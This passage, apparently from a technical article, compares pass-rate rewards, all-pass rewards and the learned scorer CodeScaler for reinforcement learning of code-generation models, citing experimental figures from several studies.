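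In one of their examples, the task is to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, modulo 12345. One program multiplies all the numbers together and then divides by each in turn. It passes 84% of the tests, but the product becomes so large that the program runs out of time on big grids. Another program has a more promising design but passes no tests because of a mistake. Using pass rates as the reward pushes the policy model toward the first approach, which can't work, and away from the second, which needs only a small repair.

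To see how common this is, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with a correct solution and judge whether it needed a small repair or took the wrong approach. Both kinds were present on 318 problems. On 116 of these (36.5%), a program with the wrong approach had a higher pass rate than every repairable one. On 57.4% of all 392 problems, the update favored a program with the wrong approach while discouraging a repairable one. These figures may be somewhat high, because DeepSeek-R1 counted any core algorithm that differed from the correct solution's as a wrong approach, and some of those programs might have worked after a repair.

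Zhu and colleagues attribute CodeScaler's advantage over test rewards to more detailed feedback, but pass rates are detailed too and did not help. If detail is part of the reason, CodeScaler's scores must track something more useful than the share of tests passed. A scorer trained on all-pass labels may, for example, learn to rank programs by how likely they are to be completely correct.

Training CodeScaler on looser labels gave mixed results. When winning solutions needed only a pass rate above 0.7, the resulting policy model averaged 37.94%, against 38.56% when they had to pass every test. The looser version scored 1.1 points higher on CodeContests and 1.8 higher on Codeforces, but 0.6 lower on LiveCodeBench and 4.8 lower on MBPP. Zhu and colleagues conclude that all-pass labels are better, which is true of the average but not of the contest benchmarks other than LiveCodeBench.

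Both of these comparisons used tests checked against known solutions. With raw synthetic tests, an all-pass reward would reject many correct programs, as all-pass labels do, so pass rates might be the better choice. Two experiments that trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on AceCoder's questions weakly suggest this. On the five benchmark scores they share, the model gained an average of 0.1 points with Zeng and colleagues' all-pass reward and 1.5 with the pass-rate reward used by Ouyang and colleagues. However, the algorithms, the questions and the length of training also differed, and no experiment has compared the two rewards on the same synthetic tests.
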